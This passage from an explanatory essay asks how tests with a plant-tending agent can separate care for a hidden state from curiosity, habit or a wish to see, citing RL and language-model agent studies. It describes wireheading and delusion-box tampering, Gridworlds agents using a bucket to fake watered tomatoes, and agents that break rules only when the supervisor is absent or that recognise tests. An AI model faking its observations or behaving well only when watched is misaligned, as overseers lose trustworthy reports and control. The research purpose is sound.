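Another advantage of testing people is that researchers can explain the situation to them. Embrey and colleagues had participants answer three questions about the instructions and excluded anyone who failed more than three times. An agent that has only ever tended a plant may not understand what a missing watering can means.

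### Looking out of habit

The main objection to the probe is that an agent with no can may still open the hatch because it learned to do so when looking was useful, or because it doesn't understand that looking is now useless. An agent that cares about the plant and has no curiosity could therefore fail the test.

Training can easily produce such habits. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer questions with the help of a search engine, rewarding it only for its answers, with no curiosity bonus and no penalty for searching. By step 50 of training, the model was searching on almost every question. The share of its searches made after it already had enough evidence kept rising, to about 50%. Yet the share of questions it could answer without searching also rose, from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

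Searching every time was a reasonable policy under this reward, because most questions needed a search and unnecessary searches weren't penalized. Opening the hatch was also reasonable if the can was always there in training, because training wouldn't have taught the network to check for one.

Training can also create the opposite habit. When Tang and colleagues penalized every search equally, the model stopped making searches it needed, and its accuracy fell. An agent penalized for looking during training might likewise leave every hatch shut, so its refusal to look in the probe would be weak evidence about whether it was curious.

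Asking an agent whether it understands that information is useless doesn't show whether it will stop seeking it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven language-model agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The agents whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, chose to answer only one of the 284 questions on which this happened. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

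An agent could reasonably call the last result useless and keep searching, since the tool sometimes recovered. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked some of the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. Telling the models that each search had a price helped only partly, and smaller models kept searching until their last permitted action. These results show that an agent can correctly describe information as useless and keep seeking it, though they don't prove that habit was the cause. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models (2026)* likewise finds that models, especially reasoning models, search unnecessarily, and that the remedies it tested helped only somewhat.

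Adding habit to the list of explanations weakens the earlier inference considerably. Suppose an agent with this habit opens any hatch with probability 0.8, and the observer initially thinks all four explanations are equally likely. If the agent opens the first hatch with the can and the new one without it, the observer should assign a probability of 0.50 to novelty-seeking and 0.46 to habit.

### Controls for habit and misunderstanding

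The lottery experiments suggest a good control. Bennett and colleagues' two sets of cards looked alike and took equally long to watch, so a habit of watching cards could not explain why people preferred the informative set. For the plant, the observer can add a hatch that shows only a blank wall and that the agent has already opened many times. A novelty-seeker has no reason to give up 1.2 to see the wall again, but an agent with a habit of opening hatches will probably do so. If the agent in the previous example leaves this hatch shut, the probability of novelty-seeking rises from 0.50 to 0.78. If the agent opens the hatch, the probability of habit rises from 0.46 to 0.89.

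The observer can also change what the agent has to do to look. Suppose the agent knows that pulling a cord uncovers the soil but has never done so. A habit of opening hatches shouldn't make it pull the cord. The table shows what each kind of agent should usually do when each look carries a penalty of 1.2.

| Test | Cares about the plant and saving water | Seeks novelty | Has a habit of opening hatches |
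|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar hatch, with the can | Opens it | Leaves it shut | Opens it |
| New hatch, without the can | Leaves it shut | Opens it | Opens it |
| Familiar hatch with a blank wall behind it | Leaves it shut | Leaves it shut | Opens it |
| New cord, with the can | Pulls it | Pulls it | Leaves it alone |
| New cord, without the can | Leaves it alone | Pulls it | Leaves it alone |

The test with the cord and the can shows whether the agent is able to use the cord. Without this test, an observer might mistake an agent that doesn't know how to pull a cord for one that has no wish to see the soil. In general, situations unlike training remove the cues that trigger a habit, but they also make misunderstandings more likely. A habit can also be broader than the observer expects, and an agent that has learned to try every unfamiliar device would pull the cord too.

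The observer should check that the agent understands the situation by looking at what it does as well as anything it says. If the agent buys a can when it lacks one, it has probably noticed that the can is missing and knows what a can is for. If it doesn't buy one, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may care about the plant but never have learned to buy anything.

The agent also needs time to adapt. In Embrey and colleagues' first experiment, the odds of choosing the worse option fell by about 1.5% with each trial, whether or not that option came with early news. A test based only on the first few choices would have overstated how much people were willing to give up. In the plant example, the observer can leave the agent without a can for many mornings until it stops opening the familiar hatch, then offer it a new hatch. An agent that had been slow to learn that looking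 was useless should leave the new hatch closed, while a novelty-seeker should open it.

This works only if the agent has a memory, because a memoryless policy can't respond to the can's absence unless its current observation shows it. Retraining such a policy without a can would teach it to stop looking, but could also remove a curiosity drive along with the habit.

An agent's decision to stop looking may also have nothing to do with whether the information is useful. Zhang and colleagues told the smaller models how many actions they had, first 8 and then 16, and the models typically answered on the last action both times. They were responding to the deadline rather than the useless results. The observer should therefore remove the can at different points in different runs, and check that the agent stops looking when the can disappears rather than after a fixed number of days.

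### When the sight itself is the goal

Even if an agent passes every check for habit and understanding, something other than curiosity may be motivating it to look. For example, an agent with an observation-based goal wants to see a healthy plant, so it has reason to open the hatch with or without a can.

Suppose the sight of a healthy plant is worth much more than 1.2 to such an agent, so that it almost always looks. Suppose also that the observer adds this goal to the original three explanations and initially considers all four equally likely. If the agent looks both with the can and without it, the probability of the observation-based goal is 0.57 and that of novelty-seeking is 0.40. If the agent looks with the can but declines without it, the probability that it cares about the plant is still 0.72, because an agent that wanted the view would almost certainly have looked without the can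 too.

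## How can care about a hidden state be told from a wish to observe it?

An agent that leaves the hatch shut when it can't help the plant may care about the plant or about nothing at all. To get direct evidence of care, the observer has to give the agent a choice in which it would sacrifice something only if it cared about the plant.

### Improving a plant that the agent will never see

Suppose the observer permanently locks every hatch but leaves the agent its watering can. Someone takes each plant away overnight, so the agent never finds out whether it lived. Watering still subtracts 2, and it raises the expected result from 7 to 8 for an agent that cares about the plant. An agent that only wants to see things loses 2 and gains nothing.

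Under the noisily rational rule used earlier, an agent that cares waters the unseen plant with probability 0.88, and any other agent does with probability 0.02. After an agent has opened the first hatch but declined a useless look, the probability that it cares is 0.72. This rises to 0.99 if the agent then waters the unseen plant and falls to 0.24 if it doesn't. Offering to sell the agent a can while the hatches are locked works in the same way, but requires the agent to understand buying.

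The agent must not expect to learn the result in any other way, such as from a score at the end of the week. An agent trained with a reward for live plants may have come to want the reward signal itself, and would then water the plants in the hope of receiving it. The observer can deal with this by giving the agent many days whose results it never learns.

The plant should also be something the agent has often seen before. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that when a model is trained to predict observations, representing a fact that no future observation could reveal does not improve its predictions. An agent that had never seen a plant might fail to water one only because its model of the world contained no plants.

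An agent may also water out of habit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes something similar in a small simulated garden, where an agent waters tomatoes by stepping on their squares. The researchers trained it on a reward function learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. The behaviour that visited more tomato squares was always the better one, so the learned function rewarded the agent whenever it entered a tomato square, even if the tomato was already wet. The agent stayed on one tomato square and didn't water the other tomatoes.

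To check whether the agent waters out of habit, the observer can tell it how likely the soil is to be dry. An agent that cares about the plant and about saving water should almost always water when the probability is 0.5 and almost never when it is 0.05. The observer can also add a second tap that leads to an empty pot. An agent that uses both taps equally may have a habit of watering, or it may want wet soil rather than a live plant.

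### Faking a healthy plant

The observer can also let the agent make the plant look healthy while it dies. This test is based on the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which of four idealised agents would use one.

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
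| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as success, as soon as possible | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces the world with a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | The improbability of everything it has observed | Does not use it consistently |

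The reinforcement-learning agent, as explained earlier, uses the box once it is sure enough that the box exists. To work out the threshold, let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it can earn by working, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it tries the box, it can expect at least P. If it works, it can expect at most P × r + (1 − P), because work could bring no more than 1 even if there were no box. It therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

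P > 1 / (2 − r)

The plant-tending agent's best routine brings 8.2 out of a possible 10, so r is 0.82. If the agent's only goal were reward, it would switch to the box by the time it was 85% sure the box existed.

The goal-seeking agent can succeed only once, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the box can fake the right observations in one step, and getting them without the box would take four, the agent uses the box when it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than one in eight. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because the real world might surprise it.

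The knowledge-seeking agent prefers the outside world to the box because observing it can rule out more of the environments the agent considers possible. Many possible worlds contain such a box, and no program the agent gives the box will produce output that helps tell those worlds apart, so the agent has to observe the real one.

Ring and Orseau call these "arguments" rather than proofs, in line with Hibbard's remark. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment, but they expect a version that is still learning to behave in much the same way.

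In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard makes a further condition explicit. A knowledge-seeking agent may prefer the world to the box if it can't predict the world and the box can't generate random observations. The agent might well use a box that could produce noise, because Ring and Orseau's definition of knowledge-seeking rewards improbable observations whatever their cause. The same kind of reward kept the entropy-seeking agents in *AIXIjs* watching a noisy tile.

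Declining the box is therefore not enough to show that an agent cares about the world. A knowledge-seeking agent would also decline it, because a flattering picture of the plant would teach it nothing, but that agent would be as interested in watching the plant die as in watching it grow.

An agent that does use the box may also keep seeking information. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent fakes only its reward, so it can still see everything else. They argue that in a simplified case where the environment can rewrite the agent's code, this agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because it can collect fake rewards only while its code is intact. It would have good reason to watch its surroundings for threats.

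### Why an agent might refuse a false picture

Hibbard instead defines utility on the agent's model of the world, as in the earlier calculation, where an unseen plant was worth 7. One of his two examples shows why such an agent avoids distorting what it observes. The agent can see a switch that changes at most once every four steps, when it takes a new value at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. It can also overwrite its own view of the switch with anything.

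With a clear view, the agent is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting its view, it averages 0.5. It gains nothing by making its guess look right, because its utility depends on the switch's position in its model.

In this example, the agent refuses to deceive itself because it needs the information. Hibbard acknowledges that in a world without chance, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to look. It would then have no reason to protect its view. An agent that cares about the plant might likewise accept a cheerful photograph over the lens, as long as the photograph didn't interfere with its work.

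*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same effect in a hypothetical agent that earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area and can tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The pictures raise its reward but also block its view. If the agent needs that view, it has less reason to cheat, even if it cares only about how many diamonds it appears to have collected.

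The observer therefore has to separate the agent's need for information from its concern for the plant. Suppose the agent knows that the soil is dry today and that it can have either water or a familiar photograph of a healthy plant, but not both. The water costs 2 and saves the plant. The photograph costs 0.5 and covers the view through the hatch for the evening, when the agent has nothing left to decide.

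An agent that cares about the plant expects a net value of 8 from the water and -0.5 from the photograph, so it almost always chooses the water. An agent that wants to see a healthy plant gets an equally good view either way, but the net value of the photograph is 1.5 higher. If it takes one of the two, it chooses the photograph with probability 0.95. An agent that is only curious usually declines both, because it would learn nothing from a familiar picture or from the survival of a watered plant.

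### What happened with tomatoes

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test of this kind, in which an agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. Each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so the agent has to keep walking round the garden to water them again. The agent can also step into a bucket, which makes every tomato look watered to it while the tomatoes actually dry out. The researchers kept a separate score, hidden from the agent, of how many tomatoes were really watered.

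Agents trained for a million steps with either of two standard learning algorithms, A2C or Rainbow, learned to collect a lot of reward by using the bucket but scored badly on the hidden measure.

The agents could hardly have learned anything else, since their training reward depended on how the tomatoes looked and the bucket was available throughout. The result shows that training can produce an agent that prioritizes how the tomatoes look over their actual condition. It doesn't show what an agent would do if its training reward had depended on their actual condition and the bucket had become available only afterwards, which is what someone testing a frozen policy needs to know.

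Leike and colleagues also ask how an agent could know that the bucket only changes what it sees. For all the agent knows, the bucket could be a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once. An agent that cared about the tomatoes and believed this would step into the bucket too. To rule out this mistaken belief, the observer can first let the agent use the photograph a few times, then take the photograph away and let the agent find the dead plant.

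Researchers often call this kind of tampering wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from other ways of exploiting a badly chosen reward, because the agent interferes with the measurement itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses the distinction as a function:

observed reward = d(inner reward)

The function d leaves the reward unchanged in an honest state, but in a deluded state it may return the same high number whatever the inner reward is. The test with the photograph checks whether the agent will give something up to improve the inner reward when changing d would be easier.

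### Two equally uncertain facts

An agent's choice of which of two hidden facts to observe can reveal care if the facts differ only in whether they affect the plant. Suppose the observer sets up two pots of soil, each independently dry with probability 0.3, and puts the plant in one of them. Each pot has a small hatch that shows only the soil, and the plant stays out of sight. The agent has looked through both hatches equally often, and today it may open only one.

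Both hatches offer the same novelty, the same average surprise and the same 0.88 bits of information about today's soil, so a curious agent should have no preference. For an agent that cares about the plant and about saving water, seeing the soil under the plant is worth 1.4 more than seeing the other soil, so it chooses that hatch with probability 0.94. Five such choices in a row are about 24 times as likely from this agent as from a curious one.

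This comparison also works for an agent that has both motives. Its curiosity adds the same value to both hatches, so any preference between them must come from something else.

The two facts have to match on whatever the agent's curiosity responds to, and the observer may not know what that is. Inverse-dynamics curiosity, for instance, favours things that the agent's own actions change, so an agent that could water only the planted pot might prefer that pot out of curiosity alone. The agent should therefore be able to water both pots, even though water does no good in the empty one. The observer should also move the plant from one pot to the other now and then, in case the agent just prefers the left hatch.

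Some kinds of curiosity are harder to match. Under the learned rewards that Zheng and colleagues studied, agents investigated uncertain objects only if one of those objects could turn out to be the best choice. An agent trained in this way might have a lasting interest in the soil under plants. Removing the can would help expose that interest, because an agent that cared about the plant would then have no reason to prefer either hatch.

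### Changing the stakes

The observer can also keep the hatch and the soil the same and change how much the answer matters. Making the plant more valuable may not do this. If a live plant is worth 20 instead of 10, an agent that can't look still waters every day, so a look still saves it only the needless watering and is still worth 1.4.

Changing the penalty for using water works better. The table shows the effect on an agent that cares about a plant worth 10 and about saving water, when each look carries a penalty of 1.2.

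| Cost of watering | Value of a look | Probability of looking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 0.50 |

When the penalty for watering is small, the agent can water every day and has little reason to check the plant. Checking is most useful when the penalty is 3, because the agent is then undecided between watering every day and never watering. Above 3, checking helps mainly by letting the agent rescue a plant it would otherwise have left to chance, and each rescue incurs the larger penalty.

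A pure novelty-seeker or information-seeker should look equally often at every price. The observer has to show the agent all the prices beforehand, so that an unfamiliar price doesn't itself make the situation novel.

Sensitivity to stakes does not prove care, however. Bode and colleagues' participants were more willing to accept pain for information they could not use when more points were at stake, and an artificial agent's curiosity might also grow with the stakes. The observer can test for this by doubling the value of the plant. An agent with this kind of curiosity should look more often, while an agent that looks only to decide whether to water should look as often as before.

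### What each explanation predicts

The table below shows what each kind of agent should usually do once it understands the situation. It includes the tests from earlier sections, with a noisy screen whose pictures never repeat. The agent has the watering can in every test except the one for useless information. In the tests with two pots and with different water prices, the hatches show only soil.

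| Explanation | Repetition: keeps opening a familiar hatch | Noise: keeps watching the screen | Useless information: opens a new hatch without the can | Unseen improvement: waters | False display: takes the photograph | Matched facts: prefers the planted pot | Stakes: looks more when water costs 3 than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the plant and saving water | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
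| Wants to see a healthy plant | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Seeks novelty | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Seeks surprise | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Seeks information about fixed rules | No | No | At first | No | No | No | No |
| Seeks information about today's soil | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Has a habit of opening hatches and watering any dry soil it sees | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
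| Is indifferent | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Some of the predictions about noise depend, as explained earlier, on how the agent measures novelty and how it represents the screen.

Four of the seven tests (repetition, noise, unseen improvement and false display) are enough to pick out four of the eight explanations: care, the wish to see a healthy plant, novelty-seeking and surprise-seeking. The other four explanations form two pairs whose members these tests can't tell apart. An agent that wants to know about today's soil behaves just like one with a habit of opening hatches, and an agent that has learned all the rules behaves like an indifferent one.

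Suppose the observer starts with all eight explanations equally likely, and each kind of agent does what the table predicts 90% of the time. If an agent keeps opening the familiar hatch, ignores the screen, waters the unseen plant and declines the photograph, the probability that it cares about the plant and saving water is 79%. Curiosity about today's soil and habit each have a probability of about 9%, because each predicts every choice except the watering. If the agent waters the unseen plant in a second, independent test, the probability of care rises to 97%.

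If the agent had not watered but had otherwise behaved the same, the probability of care would be only 4%. Habit and curiosity about today's soil would each have a probability of 39%, and repeating the same four tests could never distinguish the two. A familiar hatch with a blank wall behind it would help, because the probability of habit would rise to 85% if the agent opened it.

An observer can use a new hatch to tell an agent that seeks information about rules from an indifferent one, but only until the agent has found out what is behind the hatch. In experiments in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), an information-seeking agent with nothing left to learn wandered at random. Its choices between familiar things could not then show that it had ever been curious, so the observer would have to give it something new to learn about.

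These figures also assume that the errors are independent. If an agent waters because it misunderstands the situation, it will probably do so every time, and a second success will add much less evidence than calculated.

### When the test is too new

A curious agent may use a lever or screen just because it is new. If the agent waters an unseen plant by pulling a new lever, it may only want to find out what the lever does. The observer can let the agent use the lever until the novelty wears off, and can also provide an equally new lever that does nothing. An agent that cares about the plant should soon leave the useless lever alone but keep using the one that waters the plant.

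Unfamiliar situations can also make an agent act senselessly. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a bridge over a lake of lava, then tested them with the bridge one square further up or down. Rainbow averaged −72.5 in the test and A2C averaged −78.5, while reaching the goal was worth 50. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Someone who saw only the test might have concluded that the agents didn't mind the lava.

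*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. His goal is harmless, but his model of the world is wrong. Similarly, an agent that cares about the plant may leave it dry because it doesn't know that the lever brings water.

To check for this, the observer can give the agent the same lever with the hatch open, so that it can see the plant recover. An agent that cares about the plant should use the lever, and so should one that wants to see a healthy plant. If the agent still doesn't use it, the observer can learn very little from its failure to use the lever with the hatch shut. This check doesn't work for an agent that is only curious, because the lever provides nothing it wants. The observer would have to show in some other way that this agent could use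 the lever, perhaps by connecting the lever to a screen.

### When several motives act at once

An agent trained with both a task reward and a curiosity bonus may not match any row of the table. It might water the unseen plant because it cares about the plant, and watch the noisy screen because it seeks surprise. The observer should then treat each test as evidence about one motive. Running the tests separately also helps, because an agent that spends all its time at the screen can't water the plant, even if it cares about it.

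How much an agent will give up to water the plant can show how strong each motive is. If the hatches are locked and the soil is dry with probability 0.3, watering has a 0.3 chance of saving the plant, so an agent that values the plant at 10 will give up as much as 3 to water it. If that limit rises to 5 when the observer lets the agent see the plant in the evening, the extra 2 comes from something connected with seeing it, such as a wish to have a healthy plant in view.

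If an agent refuses to water the plant, this shows only that it doesn't care enough to give up the amount required. An agent that valued the plant at 5 would give up no more than 1.5 to water it unseen, so it would look indifferent if the observer required it to give up 2. The observer should therefore try much smaller amounts before concluding that the agent doesn't care at all.

### When the agent recognises a test

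An agent may also behave differently when someone is watching. In another of Leike and colleagues' environments, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden square. A supervisor is present in a random half of episodes, and the agent can tell when. Stepping on the square subtracts 30 from the agent's reward if the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away.

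The agents were penalized in one situation and not in the other, and they learned to tell the two apart. This required no intention to deceive anyone. Similarly, if developers had inspected the plants only on certain days during training, an agent might water unseen plants only when it saw signs of an inspection.

The observer can look for such a difference by repeating a test with and without signs of supervision. Ordinary operation can also provide tests if hatches sometimes jam and some plants leave the building before anyone has looked at them. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections during training, so that the agent always has reason to act as if someone were watching. This may improve behaviour but makes care harder to identify, since an agent that expects an inspection has a reason to water the plant even if it doesn't care about it.

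When an agent reads instructions, their wording can reveal what is being tested. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) adapted several of these environments for agents that receive written descriptions. In one, a bonus worth 5 makes most of the agent's later actions random. The description calls the bonus an "item" and doesn't mention this effect, so the agent has to discover the danger. A description of the plant test should likewise avoid words such as "care" and "fake", but it must still tell the agent what the water and the photograph do.

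None of these precautions can rule out an agent that recognises the test from a sign the observer hasn't noticed. Leike and colleagues accept a similar limit for their own environments, which can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one. They recommend combining such tests with other methods, including ones that examine what happens inside the network.

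## What is known about information-seeking in language-model agents?

Developers give language models access to search engines, files and command lines, so these agents often have to decide what to look up. An agent writes some text, which may include a command, reads what the command returns, and writes again. Some developers train language models with rewards they call curiosity or information gain, but many of these rewards have little to do with finding hidden information.

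### Rewarding unusual answers

*CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, is a method for training models on mathematics problems. It offers two bonuses on top of the usual reward for a correct answer. The first depends on how unlikely the model itself considered each token, or piece of text, in the answer it wrote. The bonus is

curiosity bonus = −(average log probability of the tokens the model wrote)

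This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model. A model could earn a large bonus by writing improbable nonsense, so the method limits what the bonus can add:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × curiosity bonus)

Here r is the reward for correctness, κ sets the limit on the bonus, and α and ω are weights. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, κ is 4 and both weights are 1. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the bonus is 0.11. If it gives every token a probability of 0.6, the formula yields 0.51, which the limit cuts to 0.25. With the bonus added, a right answer earns 1.11 at the higher probability and 1.25 at the lower, and a wrong answer earns −0.89 at the higher and −0.75 at the lower. The bonus therefore encourages unfamiliar solutions that work and penalizes confident mistakes more than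 hesitant ones.

The second bonus depends on how much several reward estimates disagree. Some training algorithms use a critic, a network that estimates the reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. *CDE* gives the critic several outputs and trains each on a different random share of the model's attempts. The model gets a larger bonus where the estimates differ more, much like an agent that seeks out places where an ensemble of networks disagrees. The average disagreement fell steadily during training, as a novelty bonus should.

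Both bonuses raised the average accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on four sets of mathematics problems. The perplexity bonus raised it from 48.2% to 50.6%. The bonus based on disagreement among 16 estimates, used with a different training algorithm, raised it from 46.5% to 48.6%. The perplexity bonus worked best when the developers kept it strong early on and then removed it abruptly. When they kept it at full strength throughout, average accuracy was no higher than without it.

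A model that learns to write unusual solutions has not necessarily learned to inspect its surroundings. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training setup, in which the state is the question plus the text written so far, and each new token is added to that text. All the randomness comes from the model's own choices. A model working on a mathematics problem in this way has no hidden surroundings to inspect. Rewarding it for unusual solutions would be like giving the plant-tending agent a bonus for moving in unusual ways, whatever the soil was like.

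Amayuelas and colleagues similarly object that *CDE* has the wrong prediction target, because its bonus concerns the model's own text and not the environment. They point out that a model can be unsure what to write for reasons unrelated to what it knows about the world.

The bonus could still affect how a model looks for information if developers used it to train an agent with tools. An unusual search query is an unlikely piece of text, so the agent would earn the bonus for the query's wording, even if the search returned nothing new. The experiments in *CDE* used only mathematics problems, so they can't show whether an agent would develop a habit of writing unusual queries or keep it after the bonus was removed.

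### Rewarding search agents for information

Other training methods reward language models for what they find. One of them, IGPO, trains agents that answer questions by searching over several turns. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) explains that after each turn, the algorithm measures the probability the model would give to the correct answer. The reward is the change in the logarithm of this probability:

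reward for a turn = log P(correct answer, after the turn) − log P(correct answer, before the turn)

If a search raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the agent earns 2 bits, using base-2 logarithms. If the next search returns irrelevant text and leaves the probability unchanged, the agent earns nothing. A misleading result that halves the probability loses the agent 1 bit. As with ordinary information gain, the agent can't earn more by spreading the same discovery over many searches.

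Several methods use related measures:

- *A²TGPO* (2026) also rewards each turn for making the correct answer more probable, and builds on IGPO's way of combining these rewards with a final reward for the answer.
- *CIGPO* (2026) applies the idea to agents that read through evidence, and measures the gain with a separate model whose weights stay fixed.
- *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which unfinished searches to continue during training.
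- *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much of the correct answer appears in the text that the agent retrieves.

These rewards depend on a correct answer that the agent doesn't have, so they aren't intrinsic rewards in the sense used so far. They also differ from a general reward for learning, because the agent gets no reward for an interesting discovery that is irrelevant to the question.

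Even so, they could create a drive that an observer might mistake for concern. Suppose developers train the plant-tending agent in this way to answer the question "Is the soil dry today?" If the agent's initial probabilities are accurate, it earns 1.74 bits for seeing dry soil and 0.51 for seeing moist soil, for an average of 0.88. An agent rewarded for information about today's soil earns the same average, so the plant-tending agent would also have reason to look whether or not it has a watering can.

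*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) instead penalises turns that add no information. In practice, the method compares the text of each new observation with earlier ones and reduces the agent's reward if it finds an exact match. This discourages the agent from getting stuck in loops, but identical text can carry new information. If the hatch shows "the soil is moist" two days in a row, the second observation counts as a repeat, even though it tells the agent about a new day. An agent watching a screen of random pictures that never repeat would never be penalised.

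### Solutions that agents see and ignore

Language-model agents do not reliably use information that would help them, whatever their training. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions to tasks where agents would probably come across them. In two sets of tasks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In the third, it was a command whose help page said that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

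The researchers recorded whether the agent saw that the solution existed and whether it then used it. Opening the file counted as using it. The ranges in the table cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Varied work on a command line | 79–81% | 37–50% |
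| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Everyday tasks with apps such as email | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Engländer and colleagues say that the agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to notice and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. This is different from a drive to explore for its own sake, because the solution was extremely useful for the task. Without the solution, gpt-oss-120b completed 44.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 81.7% when the researchers told it to find the file and run it.

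Giving an agent a file-editing tool as well as a command line made it better at fixing software but less likely to use a solution it had seen. In one comparison using gpt-oss-120b, the share of successful runs rose from 46.9% to 50.9%, while use of the solution fell from 17.4% to 11.3%. The researchers suspect that an agent with an editor starts editing before it has looked around properly.

By contrast, more reasoning led gpt-oss-120b to use more of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench, from 18% at low reasoning effort to 46% at high. On AppWorld, it used almost none at any setting. Telling the agent to explore and to investigate every file it discovered also raised use of the solution on Terminal-Bench, but only from 23% of runs to 37%. The Terminal-Bench results in the table come from runs with this instruction.

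Training on a narrow range of tasks seemed to make agents less likely to investigate. The researchers trained one version of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks, then gave both ten attempts at each AppWorld task. The narrowly trained version used the solution at least once on 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the other, though it was more likely to complete a task on a single attempt (44% compared with 35%). Training on similar tasks doesn't always reduce investigation, since a version trained on software repairs used more solutions on SWE-Bench than the version trained on command-line tasks. The researchers also tried three kinds of training intended to make agents use what they found, but none worked.

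Given these results, an observer should be cautious about treating a failure to investigate as a sign of indifference. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be pursuing its task or indifferent to it, and assumes that an agent pursuing the task would use a solution 95% of the time and an indifferent one never would. If the agent ignores the solution, the observer will put the probability that it is pursuing the task at only 5%. But if the observer knows that this kind of agent uses only 46% of the solutions it sees, the probability is 35%. At the AppWorld rate for gpt-oss-120b, which used about one in 200, it is almost exactly 50%, so the observer learns practically nothing from seeing the agent ignore the solution.

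### Ignoring a solution or refusing to use it

An agent might also leave a solution alone because using it looks like cheating. It would then have noticed the file and understood its value, but some other goal or rule would have stopped it from using the solution.

Engländer and colleagues looked for deliberate refusals by having a language model classify what each agent wrote after it saw a solution it didn't use. In 50% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent never mentioned the solution. In most of the others, it mentioned the solution and moved on. The classifier found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and it found that agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. The researchers checked 50 of these classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct each time.

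The classifier had no separate category for agents that considered the solution illegitimate. It would probably have labeled an explicit objection of that kind "prefers own approach", so such objections seem to have been rare. But a model could have learned to skip suspicious shortcuts without stating a reason. The classifier also read only the three turns after each sighting, so it might have missed a reason the agent gave later.

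The other results don't settle the matter. When the researchers told agents to run the solution file, use rose to 95%, but this instruction both drew attention to the file and gave permission to use it. When they used a milder prompt, asking agents who had just seen the file whether anything they had observed might be relevant, use rose from 37% to 53%. Some agents had evidently missed the file's relevance, although even this prompt might have suggested that the file was fair to use. Use also increased with reasoning effort, which is some evidence against deliberate avoidance, since an agent that objected to cheating might object more often when it thought for longer.

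A better test would vary permission and usefulness separately. Researchers could tell half of the agents that they may use any file they find, without mentioning the solution. They could also replace the solution with something nobody would consider cheating to use, such as a colleague's note explaining an unusual file format. If agents ignored the note as often as the solution, and permission made no difference, an objection to cheating would be unlikely to explain why they ignore the solution. The test would not show how newer models behave, since they may differ from these three in how much they notice and which shortcuts they consider acceptable.

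### Keys that open nothing

Language-model agents can also be drawn to things that don't help with their task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave the model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of small grids and asked it to walk to a goal one step at a time.

In one grid, the agent needed a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them passed over a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in an identical grid without a key.

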